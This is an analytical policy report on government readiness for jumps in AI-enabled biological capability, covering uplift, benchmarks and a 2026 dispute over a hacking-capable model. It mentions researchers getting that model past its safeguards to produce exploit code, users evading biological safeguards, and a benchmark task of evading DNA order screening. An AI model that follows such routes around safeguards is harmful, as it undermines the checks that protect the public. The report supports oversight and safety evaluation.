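# Government preparedness for sudden jumps in AI-enabled biological capability

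## What a sudden jump in biological capability would be

A sudden jump in AI-enabled biological capability is a large increase, over weeks or months, in what people can do in biology with the help of artificial intelligence. Most of what AI adds to biology is beneficial, such as helping researchers look for drugs, design vaccines and interpret genetic data. But some of the same abilities could help a person or group cause a disease outbreak. To prevent or contain such an outbreak, a government has to know when those abilities have grown and who has them.

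SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* names such a jump after Claude Mythos, the model from the AI company Anthropic whose hacking ability caught governments unprepared in 2026. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risk, stresses one difference between hacking and biology. Hacking takes place inside computers, so a model that finds a flaw in a program can go straight on to exploit it. In biology, somebody has to obtain materials, find equipment and make a procedure work. SecureBio therefore expects dangerous ability to appear along a spectrum, with no single clear threshold. A jump would be a rapid move along that spectrum, and people could reasonably disagree about when it began.

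### Two kinds of AI system

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, work in ordinary language and computer code. They can pull together findings from hundreds of papers, explain them at the reader's level, draft a plan of work and suggest why an experiment failed. Jasper Götting of SecureBio says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that typing a question and getting everything in one answer is very different from hunting for the pieces and probably failing. This is his answer to sceptics who used to say that all the information was already on the internet.

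Biological design tools are narrower. They learn from biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and predict or design biological molecules. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. Before 2020, determining a single shape could take a laboratory months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. AlphaFold has now predicted more than 200 million. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute in the United States, handles DNA much as a chatbot handles text and can propose new sequences. Richard Moulange, a biosecurity researcher, described it to 80,000 Hours as a genomic language model.

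Users of these tools have to know what to put in and how to interpret what comes out. The Transformer reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a protein in AlphaFold's database and could make little of the results. AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks and operate other software, are reducing the need for this expertise because they can now run specialised tools and explain the output in plain words. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, found little research on how much this helps beginners.

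Developers also have less control over most biological design tools than over most frontier models. Most frontier models run on their developers' own computers, so a developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Most biological design tools are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them and the developer cannot recall them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries. The analysts who made that count examined 57 of the leading tools closely and judged 13 of them (about 23%) potentially dangerous. Eight of those 13 (61.5%) were fully open-source. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that developers restrict access to the riskier tools more tightly. In another survey, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, only 3% of 375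 biological tools had any safeguards.

### What stands between a design and an outbreak

A digital design for a pathogen cannot infect anyone until someone makes it. *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report to the US Congress, notes that the maker does not know whether a design works until they have tested it. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, calls the gap between design and product the "digital–physical divide" and concludes that biological design tools help mainly on the digital side, with ideas and designs. Crossing the divide takes materials, some of which are legally controlled, as well as equipment, a working laboratory and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up at the bench and rarely write down.

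Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, treat an attack as a chain of stages, running from the first plan to a release, in which every stage must succeed. The probability of overall success is then a product:

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k$$

Here each $p_i$ is the chance of getting through stage *i*, given success at all earlier stages. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person has a 50% chance of producing a sound plan and a 2% chance of then carrying out the practical work. The attempt succeeds 1% of the time. A perfect adviser on planning raises that to 2%, which is the most that help with planning alone can achieve. An adviser who leaves the planning alone but lifts the practical chance from 2% to 20% raises the total to 10%. A model can therefore perform very well at the first stage while changing the overall chance of success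 very little. For this reason, Anterola and colleagues would have a biological alarm respond to gains at the physical and practical stages and disregard further gains in information.

They also give two reasons not to rely heavily on the product. First, a stage with several ways through it protects less than the difficulty of any one way suggests. Second, the barriers change, because automated laboratories and better AI guidance can turn a problem of skill into a problem of information, where AI is strong. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, reaches much the same view of the physical bottlenecks: they "still matter, but they are weakening."

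Another barrier is that hardly anyone wants to carry out a biological attack. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biological and biomedical sciences, Transformer reports, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. That record is reassuring about trained biologists, but it is less informative about a world in which someone with the motive no longer needs the skill. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University counts fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history, too few to tell whether lack of knowledge has held attackers back. With so few attacks, nobody can check the probabilities in the chain against real outcomes, so they are expert judgements and will probably remain so.

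### Uplift and its two forms

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with the tools they already have. AI safety researchers use the word mostly when they ask whether AI makes a harmful act easier. The word came into use in several fields at once, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids using it as a main label, partly because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always show.

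Any figure for uplift depends on which other tools the model is compared with. Many studies compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. OpenAI measures one of its biological thresholds against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines significant uplift as giving a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else." With a 2021 baseline, measured uplift grows with every release and includes capabilities everyone has had for years. Under Anthropic's definition, a model's uplift falls to zero once a rival releases an equally capable one, even though the public is no safer. To detect a jump, a government needs to compare the newest model with the best one people could use just before it.

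Uplift either lets more people do what experts already can or lets experts do what nobody could before. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which reports on a meeting of more than 50 specialists in Washington, calls the first "lowering barriers" and the second "raising the ceiling". *Risky Business*, from NTI, a US organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls them "novice uplift" and "expert enhancement".

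Anthropic's capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which stronger precautions are meant to apply, follow a similar division. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety document released with the model in September 2026, defines the lower threshold as significant help to people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, in producing and using known types of weapon with catastrophic potential. A model reaches the upper threshold if it can substitute for scarce human expertise, so that a well-funded team could develop a novel weapon without recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists. Anthropic was not sure whether Mythos 5.1 met the lower threshold and treated it as if it did. It judged that the model fell short of the upper threshold because the model had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert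 would catch.

The two forms raise risk in different ways. Anterola and colleagues express risk as the number of attempts in a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm a success causes. Wider access to existing skills raises the first two terms, while a new ability in expert hands raises the third and can do so even if the number of attempts stays the same. Preparation also differs, because health agencies may already have tests, drugs or vaccines for a known disease but would start with less for a new one.

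Specialists disagree about who gains more. The Belfer Center ranks lower barriers first among near-term risks and treats AI-assisted design as the graver danger later. Most of the experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about people with training, such as a disgruntled virologist, than about beginners. Chan and colleagues break the question down by type of actor, which seems more useful than a single answer. A lone amateur gains information but is still stuck on the practical work. An organised group can pool its skills and act on the information. Insiders in a legitimate laboratory are already past many of the checks. A state with its own weapons programme gains proportionally least because it starts from a high level, but even a modest gain could matter more there because it already has the staff and equipment to exploit it.

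### Ability, access and knowledge

When people say that AI has made a leap in biology, they may mean any of three changes.

One kind is a jump in ability, where the best model can do something that no model could do before. In March 2025 the National Academies wrote that no available biological tool could design a virus from scratch. That careful assessment needed updating within six months. In September researchers reported that they had used Evo models to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses worked. The result only partly contradicted the assessment, because the team started from a known virus and the new ones stayed fairly close to it. Chan and colleagues, writing in September 2026, also knew of no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen that was then shown to work in the laboratory.

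Another is a jump in access, in which the best model stays the same but more people can use its capabilities. An open-weight release has this effect, and so does a failure of the safeguards (refusals, filters and account checks) that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Anterola and colleagues represent access as a multiplier on expected harm. Ordinary public access through a developer's service counts as 1, access limited to checked users counts as less than 1, and open weights can count as more than 1. The values are their own estimates, but they are right that the same model can carry very different risks depending on how it is released.

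Access to a model's biological capability can change even when the model does not, as happened with Anthropic's Fable 5. At launch, Anthropic blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model instead. In August 2026 it redrew the filter and cut those diversions by about 85%, but it still withheld virology and other research that could be used for harm as well as medicine. Its later model Mythos 5.2, which is highly capable in biology research, is available only to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. However, according to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that some users had got past its biological safeguards and regional restrictions. They were working scientists, and the company did not assert that they meant harm.

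The last is a jump in what officials know, which can come long after the other two. The Federation of American Scientists records that at the Washington meeting in June 2025, one participant pointed out that the research then shaping policy had appeared in 2024 and dealt with models from 2022. Secrecy and law add to the delay. Governments classify much of the relevant data, and researchers usually study harmless tasks that resemble weapons work, because testing it directly could break national law or an international treaty. One good trial can therefore suddenly change officials' assessment even when no model has changed.

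Capability, official knowledge and general access can jump at different times, as an invented case shows. In March a company finishes a model that is far better than its predecessor at guiding practical laboratory work, and it opens those abilities to forty vetted laboratories. In June a government institute completes its tests and informs ministers. In October another developer releases an open-weight model that is just as good. Ministers therefore have at least four months of warning before unvetted people can use such a model. If the open-weight release came in April instead, with the same models and tests, ministers would hear about the danger two months after anyone could have downloaded the model.

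### The public bodies involved

AI testing institutes look for changes in ability. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) both test frontier models, and OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* names them as partners. Science and health agencies fund biological research, watch for outbreaks and pay for vaccine and treatment development; in the United States they include the National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Security services judge who might want to use such abilities. In their 2026 threat assessment, which Anthropic cites, the US intelligence agencies consider it likely that several states maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A coordinating office at the centre of government has to combine these partial views and decide which agency acts. In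 Washington, this role falls partly to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

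## How governments reacted to the jump in AI hacking ability in 2026

In the spring of 2026, AI models suddenly became much better at hacking, and the US government had no settled way to respond. Within three months, Anthropic had held back one model to give defenders time, the president had signed an order on testing such models, and the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two newer ones. The episode is probably the closest officials have come to a rehearsal for a similar jump in biological capability.

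### A head start for defenders

On April 7 Anthropic announced a preview version of Claude Mythos but did not release it to the public. The model was exceptionally good at finding vulnerabilities, the software flaws that let intruders in. According to Nolan (2026), the company worried that the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic therefore offered it first to organisations whose software many others depend on. *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's introduction to the programme, lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million for groups that secure open-source software.

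Attackers and defenders both start by finding a software flaw. A defender who finds one first can write a patch and send it to users. Once users install the patch, no later attacker can exploit that flaw on their systems, however good the attacker's model, so a head start of a few weeks can give lasting protection. But this works only if defenders write and distribute the patch and users install it.

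Mythos Preview had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, agreed that the industry needed time to prepare. Anthropic's figure is the number of flaws found. The programme's effect on security depends on how many of those flaws the partners fixed and how quickly users installed the fixes, which an announcement on the first day could not show.

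The public version of the technology came out on June 9, nine weeks after the announcement. Its safeguards against hacking were meant to extend defenders' head start beyond those nine weeks. Defenders would keep some advantage until the safeguards failed or another developer released an equally capable model without them.

Anthropic alone decided who counted as a defender. All eleven launch partners have their headquarters in the United States, and most are very large. Starting with large companies is sensible because one fix by Microsoft or Apple can protect a huge number of machines, but it does little for a small hospital with old software and nobody to update it. Whether the same method could work in biology is a separate question, because there is no patch for a human body.

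### Executive Order 14409

Anthropic's announcement prompted work on a presidential order. According to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the president declined to sign an earlier draft because it was too regulatory. The version he signed on June 2 was almost the same, except that a review period was 30 days instead of 90.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is only three pages long in the Federal Register, and much of it is about defending computers. Section 2 gives agencies 30 days to speed up work on protecting government systems. It also instructs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI-based defensive tools, which fills part of the gap left by Anthropic's choice of partners. The Treasury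 must set up a clearinghouse where government and industry can divide up the search for flaws, check what they find and decide which patches should go out first.

Section 3 deals with the models themselves. It gives the Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, 60 days to build the following process:

1. Officials develop classified benchmarks, or standard tests, of the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models.
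2. They set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes this determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered.
4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
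5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that the people who defend critical infrastructure get the model early.

Each of the last three steps is voluntary. The 30 days are a maximum, counted back from release to the trusted partners, which may be on a different date from public release. If a developer finishes a covered model on March 1 and gives the government the full 30 days, the partners can have the model on March 31, and the order does not prevent the developer from releasing it to the public that same day. The order sets no minimum gap between those two releases, so it does not guarantee defenders a head start.

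Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for a new model. The disclaimer applies only to section 3, and the order did not change the Commerce Department's existing powers under export-control law, which governs the technology that foreign countries and people may receive.

The order also contains only part of a useful trigger, meaning an observable event that officials agree on in advance and pair with a specific action. In the order, the event is a high score on a classified test, and the action is early access for the government and for defenders. The order does not specify what happens if the government finds something alarming during its 30 days, and officials had to make that decision less than two weeks later.

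### A threshold for hacking only

The order defines a "covered" model solely by its skill at hacking and never mentions biology or disease. The agencies in charge specialise in finance, intelligence and computer security. The order requires no health agency to take part, although "other agencies" may join as appropriate.

This may matter less for general-purpose models, because a frontier model that is very good at biology will often be very good with software too. The NSA might well designate such a model for its hacking ability, and officials would then have early access to it for 30 days, but no instruction to test its biology. The larger gap concerns biological design tools. They cannot break into a computer, so they would score zero on a hacking benchmark however dangerous their designs were.

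Later policy may have added a biological threshold. The White House issued a presidential memorandum on AI and national security, NSPM-11, on June 5, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Officials reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August, but they did not publish it, so the public cannot check whether it covers biology.

Anthropic has since made a broader commitment than the order, promising in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) to give government testers early access to any model that advances the frontier "in areas relevant to national security". This would presumably include biology, but rival companies could decline to make the same promise.

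### The release and withdrawal of Fable

On June 9 Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of Project Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public with filters that blocked hacking requests. The filters also blocked many harmless requests, because Anthropic had deliberately left a wide margin for error. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards and had found no method that worked universally.

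Fable 5 had been on the market for three days when Anthropic received an export-control directive at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, June 12. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both versions, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it cut off all of them. 9to5Mac, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's later account says only that the order took effect immediately.

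Anthropic may have heard of the problem before the 90 minutes. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that officials had asked the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the government's concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence.

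The concern came from a report by researchers at Amazon, whose cloud-computing arm was a Glasswing partner. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

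The dispute was largely about uplift and what to compare the model with. Anthropic argued that Fable had given the Amazon researchers nothing they could not have got from a model already on the market. If governments recalled models for such leaks, the company wrote, new releases across the industry would essentially stop. The best reply is that even a harmless leak shows that safeguards can fail, and these safeguards were on a model that could find and exploit flaws better than any other. Officials could reasonably worry about what the next leak would release. Anthropic's tests show that this incident was minor, but not how much risk of a serious one a government should accept.

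The government had also helped test the safeguards before launch, so lack of access to the model does not explain what happened. New evidence arrived after release, from outside the official tests, and there was no agreed procedure for judging how serious it was. The process in Order 14409 could not help, because the order was ten days old and the process was not due until August 1.

On June 26 the government let more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both versions on June 30, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, judged both extraordinarily strong. SecureBio notes that the Commerce Department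 kept the right to reimpose the controls.

Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for such incidents with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would rate a failure of safeguards by how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. The Amazon report would have scored close to zero on the first measure, and officials who still chose to act would have had to explain why.

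Throughout this period, Anthropic itself decided how to limit Fable's biological abilities. It wrote that the model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. The directive followed a report about software flaws. If Anthropic had set a looser biology filter, nothing in Order 14409 would have alerted the government.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was the next company to deal with the government's new approach. It had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but on June 26, the day Mythos 5 began to return, the company announced the model and released it only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the government had requested it. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*, citing Politico, reports that OpenAI consulted the White House's science office and the National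 Cyber Director's staff.

Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list of partners. OpenAI said it had shared their names with the government. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk-intelligence firm RANE, says the government vetted them. OpenAI also said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. On July 8, twelve days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

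This request was less disruptive than the withdrawal of Fable. It came before release, so no customer lost a service, and defenders could use the model while everyone else waited. But the Commerce Department had just shut down the best models of OpenAI's main rival, and it is unclear how free OpenAI felt to refuse.

### Judgements on the American response

SecureBio calls the early access in April an "ad hoc success" that worked because one company chose to behave responsibly, but it describes the government's response in June as improvised and carried on through informal back channels. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico, according to PYMNTS, that officials had dismissed the risks and had therefore done "no preparatory work" and hired none of the experts they needed.

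The choice of legal tool supports this criticism. The government said it feared that hostile users would get past Fable's safeguards. But an export control restricts access by nationality, which is a poor guide to who is hostile, and Anthropic could not check users' nationality. A rule aimed at foreigners therefore led to a worldwide shutdown that also left American defenders without Mythos 5 for two weeks. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises Alan Rozenshtein's conclusion that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it.

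The response arguably worked. Defenders got their head start. The government took a model off the market worldwide in one evening, which many people would have doubted it could do. The public had the model back in less than three weeks, with a tighter filter. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argues that the order turned good industry practice into a standard procedure and gave the government earlier knowledge of new capabilities. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, also saw the order as the basis for a workable system, though she thought it should have been mandatory.

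The government was therefore able to stop people using a model after its release, which would matter in a biological emergency too. However, this works only for models that run on their developer's computers. If Fable had been open-weight, as most biological design tools are, users would have downloaded copies during its three days on the market, and Anthropic could not have recalled them after receiving a government letter.

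Other critics worry less about the improvisation than about the approval system it has become. On June 26 the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the supposedly voluntary order as an involuntary system of preapproval. In August Adam Conner argued in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government's steps together amount to a licence, even though no single step creates one. The government sets a standard that it keeps secret, helps to decide who gets a model early, has shown what can happen to a company that resists, and then clears the model for public release. The two think tanks are on different sides of American politics, which makes their agreement more persuasive. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have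 done the same, but he objects to an unchecked power that a president could use to reward friends and punish critics.

Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in Lawfare in October, notes that the framework was still unpublished. It was unclear which models the framework covered, who could read it and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that only the participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, would see the details.

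"De facto licensing" seems a fair description, at least for the most capable models. A developer that knows the Commerce Department can shut down its product overnight will be reluctant to release one over the government's objection. An ordinary licensing law would impose the same burden, but it would normally include published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. Anthropic itself said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute, and several bills in Congress would move toward such a process. Some secrecy would still be necessary. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers at least know whether the rules apply to them.

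A secret framework would hinder defence more in biology than in hacking. Several of the companies that see the hacking framework also have to write the patches. Defence against an outbreak depends on hospitals, local health departments and vaccine makers, and the companies named include none of these.

### The view from Britain

The British government, through UK AISI, helped test Fable's safeguards before the dispute began. The June 12 directive then barred all foreign nationals from accessing the model, which on its face included the British officials who had just been testing it. Mythos 5 returned on June 26, first to American organisations. Four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating with the US government over access for its international partners.

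*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, sees a broader shift in which access to frontier models moves out of open politics and becomes a matter of national security. Britain and other allies depend on American models, so an institute that tests them, or a health agency that uses one to analyse an outbreak, could lose access overnight because of a decision it had no part in. *License to model* (2026), a guide by the law firm HSF Kramer for companies outside the United States, noted in July that the US government had not yet published the procedures, standards or definitions it would apply.

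### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

Six months after the Fable dispute, the US government was much better placed to handle another unwelcome surprise from AI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI independently discovered weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography. Cryptography scrambles data using mathematical problems that outsiders cannot practically solve, and the weaknesses were in the mathematics itself. In their joint statement of December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote that they had promptly told the US government and worked out with it what to disclose and when.

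The public first heard from the government on December 2, when the NSA advised the operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind based on different mathematics. Some companies had advance notice. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), a collection of early reactions, quotes Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare. Prince wrote that officials had briefed him but that he could not give all the details yet. He advised people to assume that the two most common families of older encryption were affected. Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, publicly backed the move to post-quantum cryptography.

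Within a day, British cybersecurity officials confirmed that the discovery was real and affected cryptography in current use, but said there was "no immediate threat". A hospital manager who read this alongside the NSA's word "immediately" might not know whether to act that week or that year. Both messages can be true, because an attacker may need a long time to rediscover the weaknesses, but a large organisation also needs a long time to replace its encryption and so has to start early.

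The main difference from June is that the replacement already existed. NIST, the US standards agency, had approved post-quantum standards because of a different danger, that future quantum computers would break the older methods. The NSA already had a January 1 deadline for its own set of replacements (Otto 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Officials could therefore tell people exactly what to do without revealing what was wrong. If the same discovery had come before anyone had worked on the quantum problem, the government could have warned the public but not offered a remedy.

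The two companies have withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders cannot work out how long the government had to prepare. Order 14409 does not require developers to report such findings, so the disclosure depended on the companies' goodwill, as did the early access in April. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can break the encryption, and new encryption will not protect what they have already copied.

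Switching to a replacement takes months, even once the replacement is finished. Anthropic and OpenAI knew of the weaknesses before anyone else and have strong reasons to hurry, but they don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027. They expect to move the most critical ones sooner.

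## Test scores as a warning sign

Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses through their own research. Nobody can safely test directly whether a model could help someone cause an outbreak. Most early evidence in biology comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. The scores have risen fairly steadily since 2025, but they measure danger only indirectly, and several common testing problems can hide a rise in ability or make one appear where there is none.

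### The Virology Capabilities Test

The usual starting point is SecureBio's 2025 Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Its 322 questions cover practical laboratory work with viruses, and many ask why an experiment went wrong. SecureBio chose methods with both beneficial and harmful uses and left out openly hazardous material. Virologists with doctorates or in doctoral training wrote the questions and reviewed each other's work.

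Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and offers four to ten statements. A model gets the mark only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing on a ten-statement question would succeed about once in a thousand tries.

This marking also makes scores look worse than the knowledge behind them. If someone judges each of a question's six statements correctly 78% of the time, and the judgements are independent, the chance of getting all six right is 0.78⁶, or about 22%. Raising the accuracy per statement to 87% raises the score to about 43%, so a fairly modest improvement in knowledge can nearly double the score.

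Those two scores are close to the real results for experts and for the best model of early 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), 36 virology experts averaged 22.1%. Richard Moulange told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that the experts saw only questions from fields where they had claimed expertise. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 45%, and the best teams of experts reached about 40%.

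TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, an online tracker, lists scores up to November 2025, and SecureBio has tested the leading models since then.

| Model | Date | VCT score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 35% | TakeoverBench |
| o3 | April 2025 | 44% | TakeoverBench |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% | TakeoverBench |
| GPT-5.5, before release | April 2026 | 52.0% | SecureBio |
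| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% | SecureBio |
| GPT-6 Astra, before release | September 2026 | 57.8% | SecureBio, in OpenAI's system card |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to outscore every expert who took the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), and GPT-5.5 was the second. The VCT tests whether a model can diagnose a failed experiment from a description, a skill that many people expected to remain a barrier. It cannot test whether a beginner could physically carry out the model's advice, which only trials with human participants can measure.

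### From answering questions to doing tasks

SecureBio has built similar tests for general molecular biology, for work on pathogens of particular concern, and for knowledge that only a few specialists have. The last of these, World-Class Bio, has 96 questions with free-form answers, which SecureBio marks against a list of points that an answer must or must not contain.

Newer benchmarks give an AI agent a job to finish. The tasks in *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) include planning DNA orders, trying to get past order-screening software, and writing code for a laboratory robot. In ReproBAIT, another SecureBio test, an agent has to rebuild a published biological AI tool using only the paper that describes it. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that Sol recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average.

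These tasks are closer to real work than a quiz is, but they are still digital rather than physical, and AI was already strong at digital work.

### The Bio Capabilities Index

With more than a dozen measures, officials need some way to see the overall trend. SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index combines results from several benchmarks into one number per model. SecureBio uses the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure from the research organisation Epoch AI. That method works as follows:

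1. Testers collect each model's scores on the various benchmarks. SecureBio runs its tests with identical settings so that the scores are comparable.
2. They assume that each model *m* has one overall ability, $C_m$, and that each benchmark *b* has a difficulty, $D_b$, and a steepness, $a_b$, which describes how sharply scores rise as ability grows.
3. They predict each score with an S-shaped curve:

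$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

4. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that bring all the predictions as close as possible to the real scores.
5. Because the resulting scale has no natural zero or unit, they fix it by giving chosen reference models set values.

Suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 0 and a hard one has difficulty 2, both with a steepness of 1. A model with ability 2 would score 88% on the easy benchmark and 50% on the hard one. A model with ability 3 would score 95% and 73%. The models' abilities differ by one unit, but their scores on the easy benchmark differ by only 7 percentage points. The method accounts for this, so it can compare an old model tested only on easy benchmarks with a new one tested only on hard benchmarks, provided enough other models were tested on both.

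According to SecureBio, scores on the index have clearly risen across model generations. Some newer models score below older ones from the same family because they refuse more questions. SecureBio argues that the upward trend is real because models keep improving on the tasks they do answer. This is reasonable evidence about general skill in biology but weaker evidence about the most dangerous skills, since the tasks that models refuse are likely the ones that worry officials most.

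A single number can also hide changes in different directions. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on the VCT, roughly matched it on pathogens of concern (65.9% against 66.5%) and did worse on World-Class Bio (61.6% against 67.6%). The index is useful for spotting a broad trend, but it might barely move if a model suddenly became much better at one dangerous skill and stayed the same at everything else.

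### What the developers report

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and treats it as able to give beginners meaningful help with known biological threats. OpenAI draws on four tests of practical knowledge for that judgement, each with its own threshold. Three of the thresholds are roughly what the top fifth of experts scored, and the threshold for the test of hard-to-find knowledge is based on the experts' most common answers.

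| Type of task | Refusals counted as wrong | Refusals counted as right | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Fixing errors in published procedures | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Hard-to-find practical knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished procedures | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Oddly, Astra beat the expert threshold on unpublished procedures but missed it on well-known published ones. The two thresholds come from different groups of scientists, one of 12 and one of 19. In a group of 12, the cutoff for the top fifth depends on two or three people, so these thresholds are rough.

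OpenAI also looks for signs that a model could help an expert create something new. For this it asks the model to predict the results of real laboratory experiments, most of them unpublished. Astra fell short of the threshold on all four tests:

- In a test on variants of a viral protein, the score measures how well the model ranks the variants, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Astra scored 0.528, against a threshold of 0.600. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.529.
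- On the effects of small changes to a human protein, Astra improved on Sol's 0.30 but reached only 0.40, against a threshold of 0.60.
- It was also well short on how viruses interact with host cells and on how a virus that infects bacteria would evolve.

OpenAI describes these thresholds as preliminary. For the three newest tests, it drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

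Anthropic's recent results show a similar pattern of strong knowledge and weaker judgement. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, reports only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 in biology and no improvement on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below Anthropic's upper threshold. Mythos 5.2 followed in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that the model was very good at literature review and computational analysis but still showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". It cited papers that were only loosely relevant and overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

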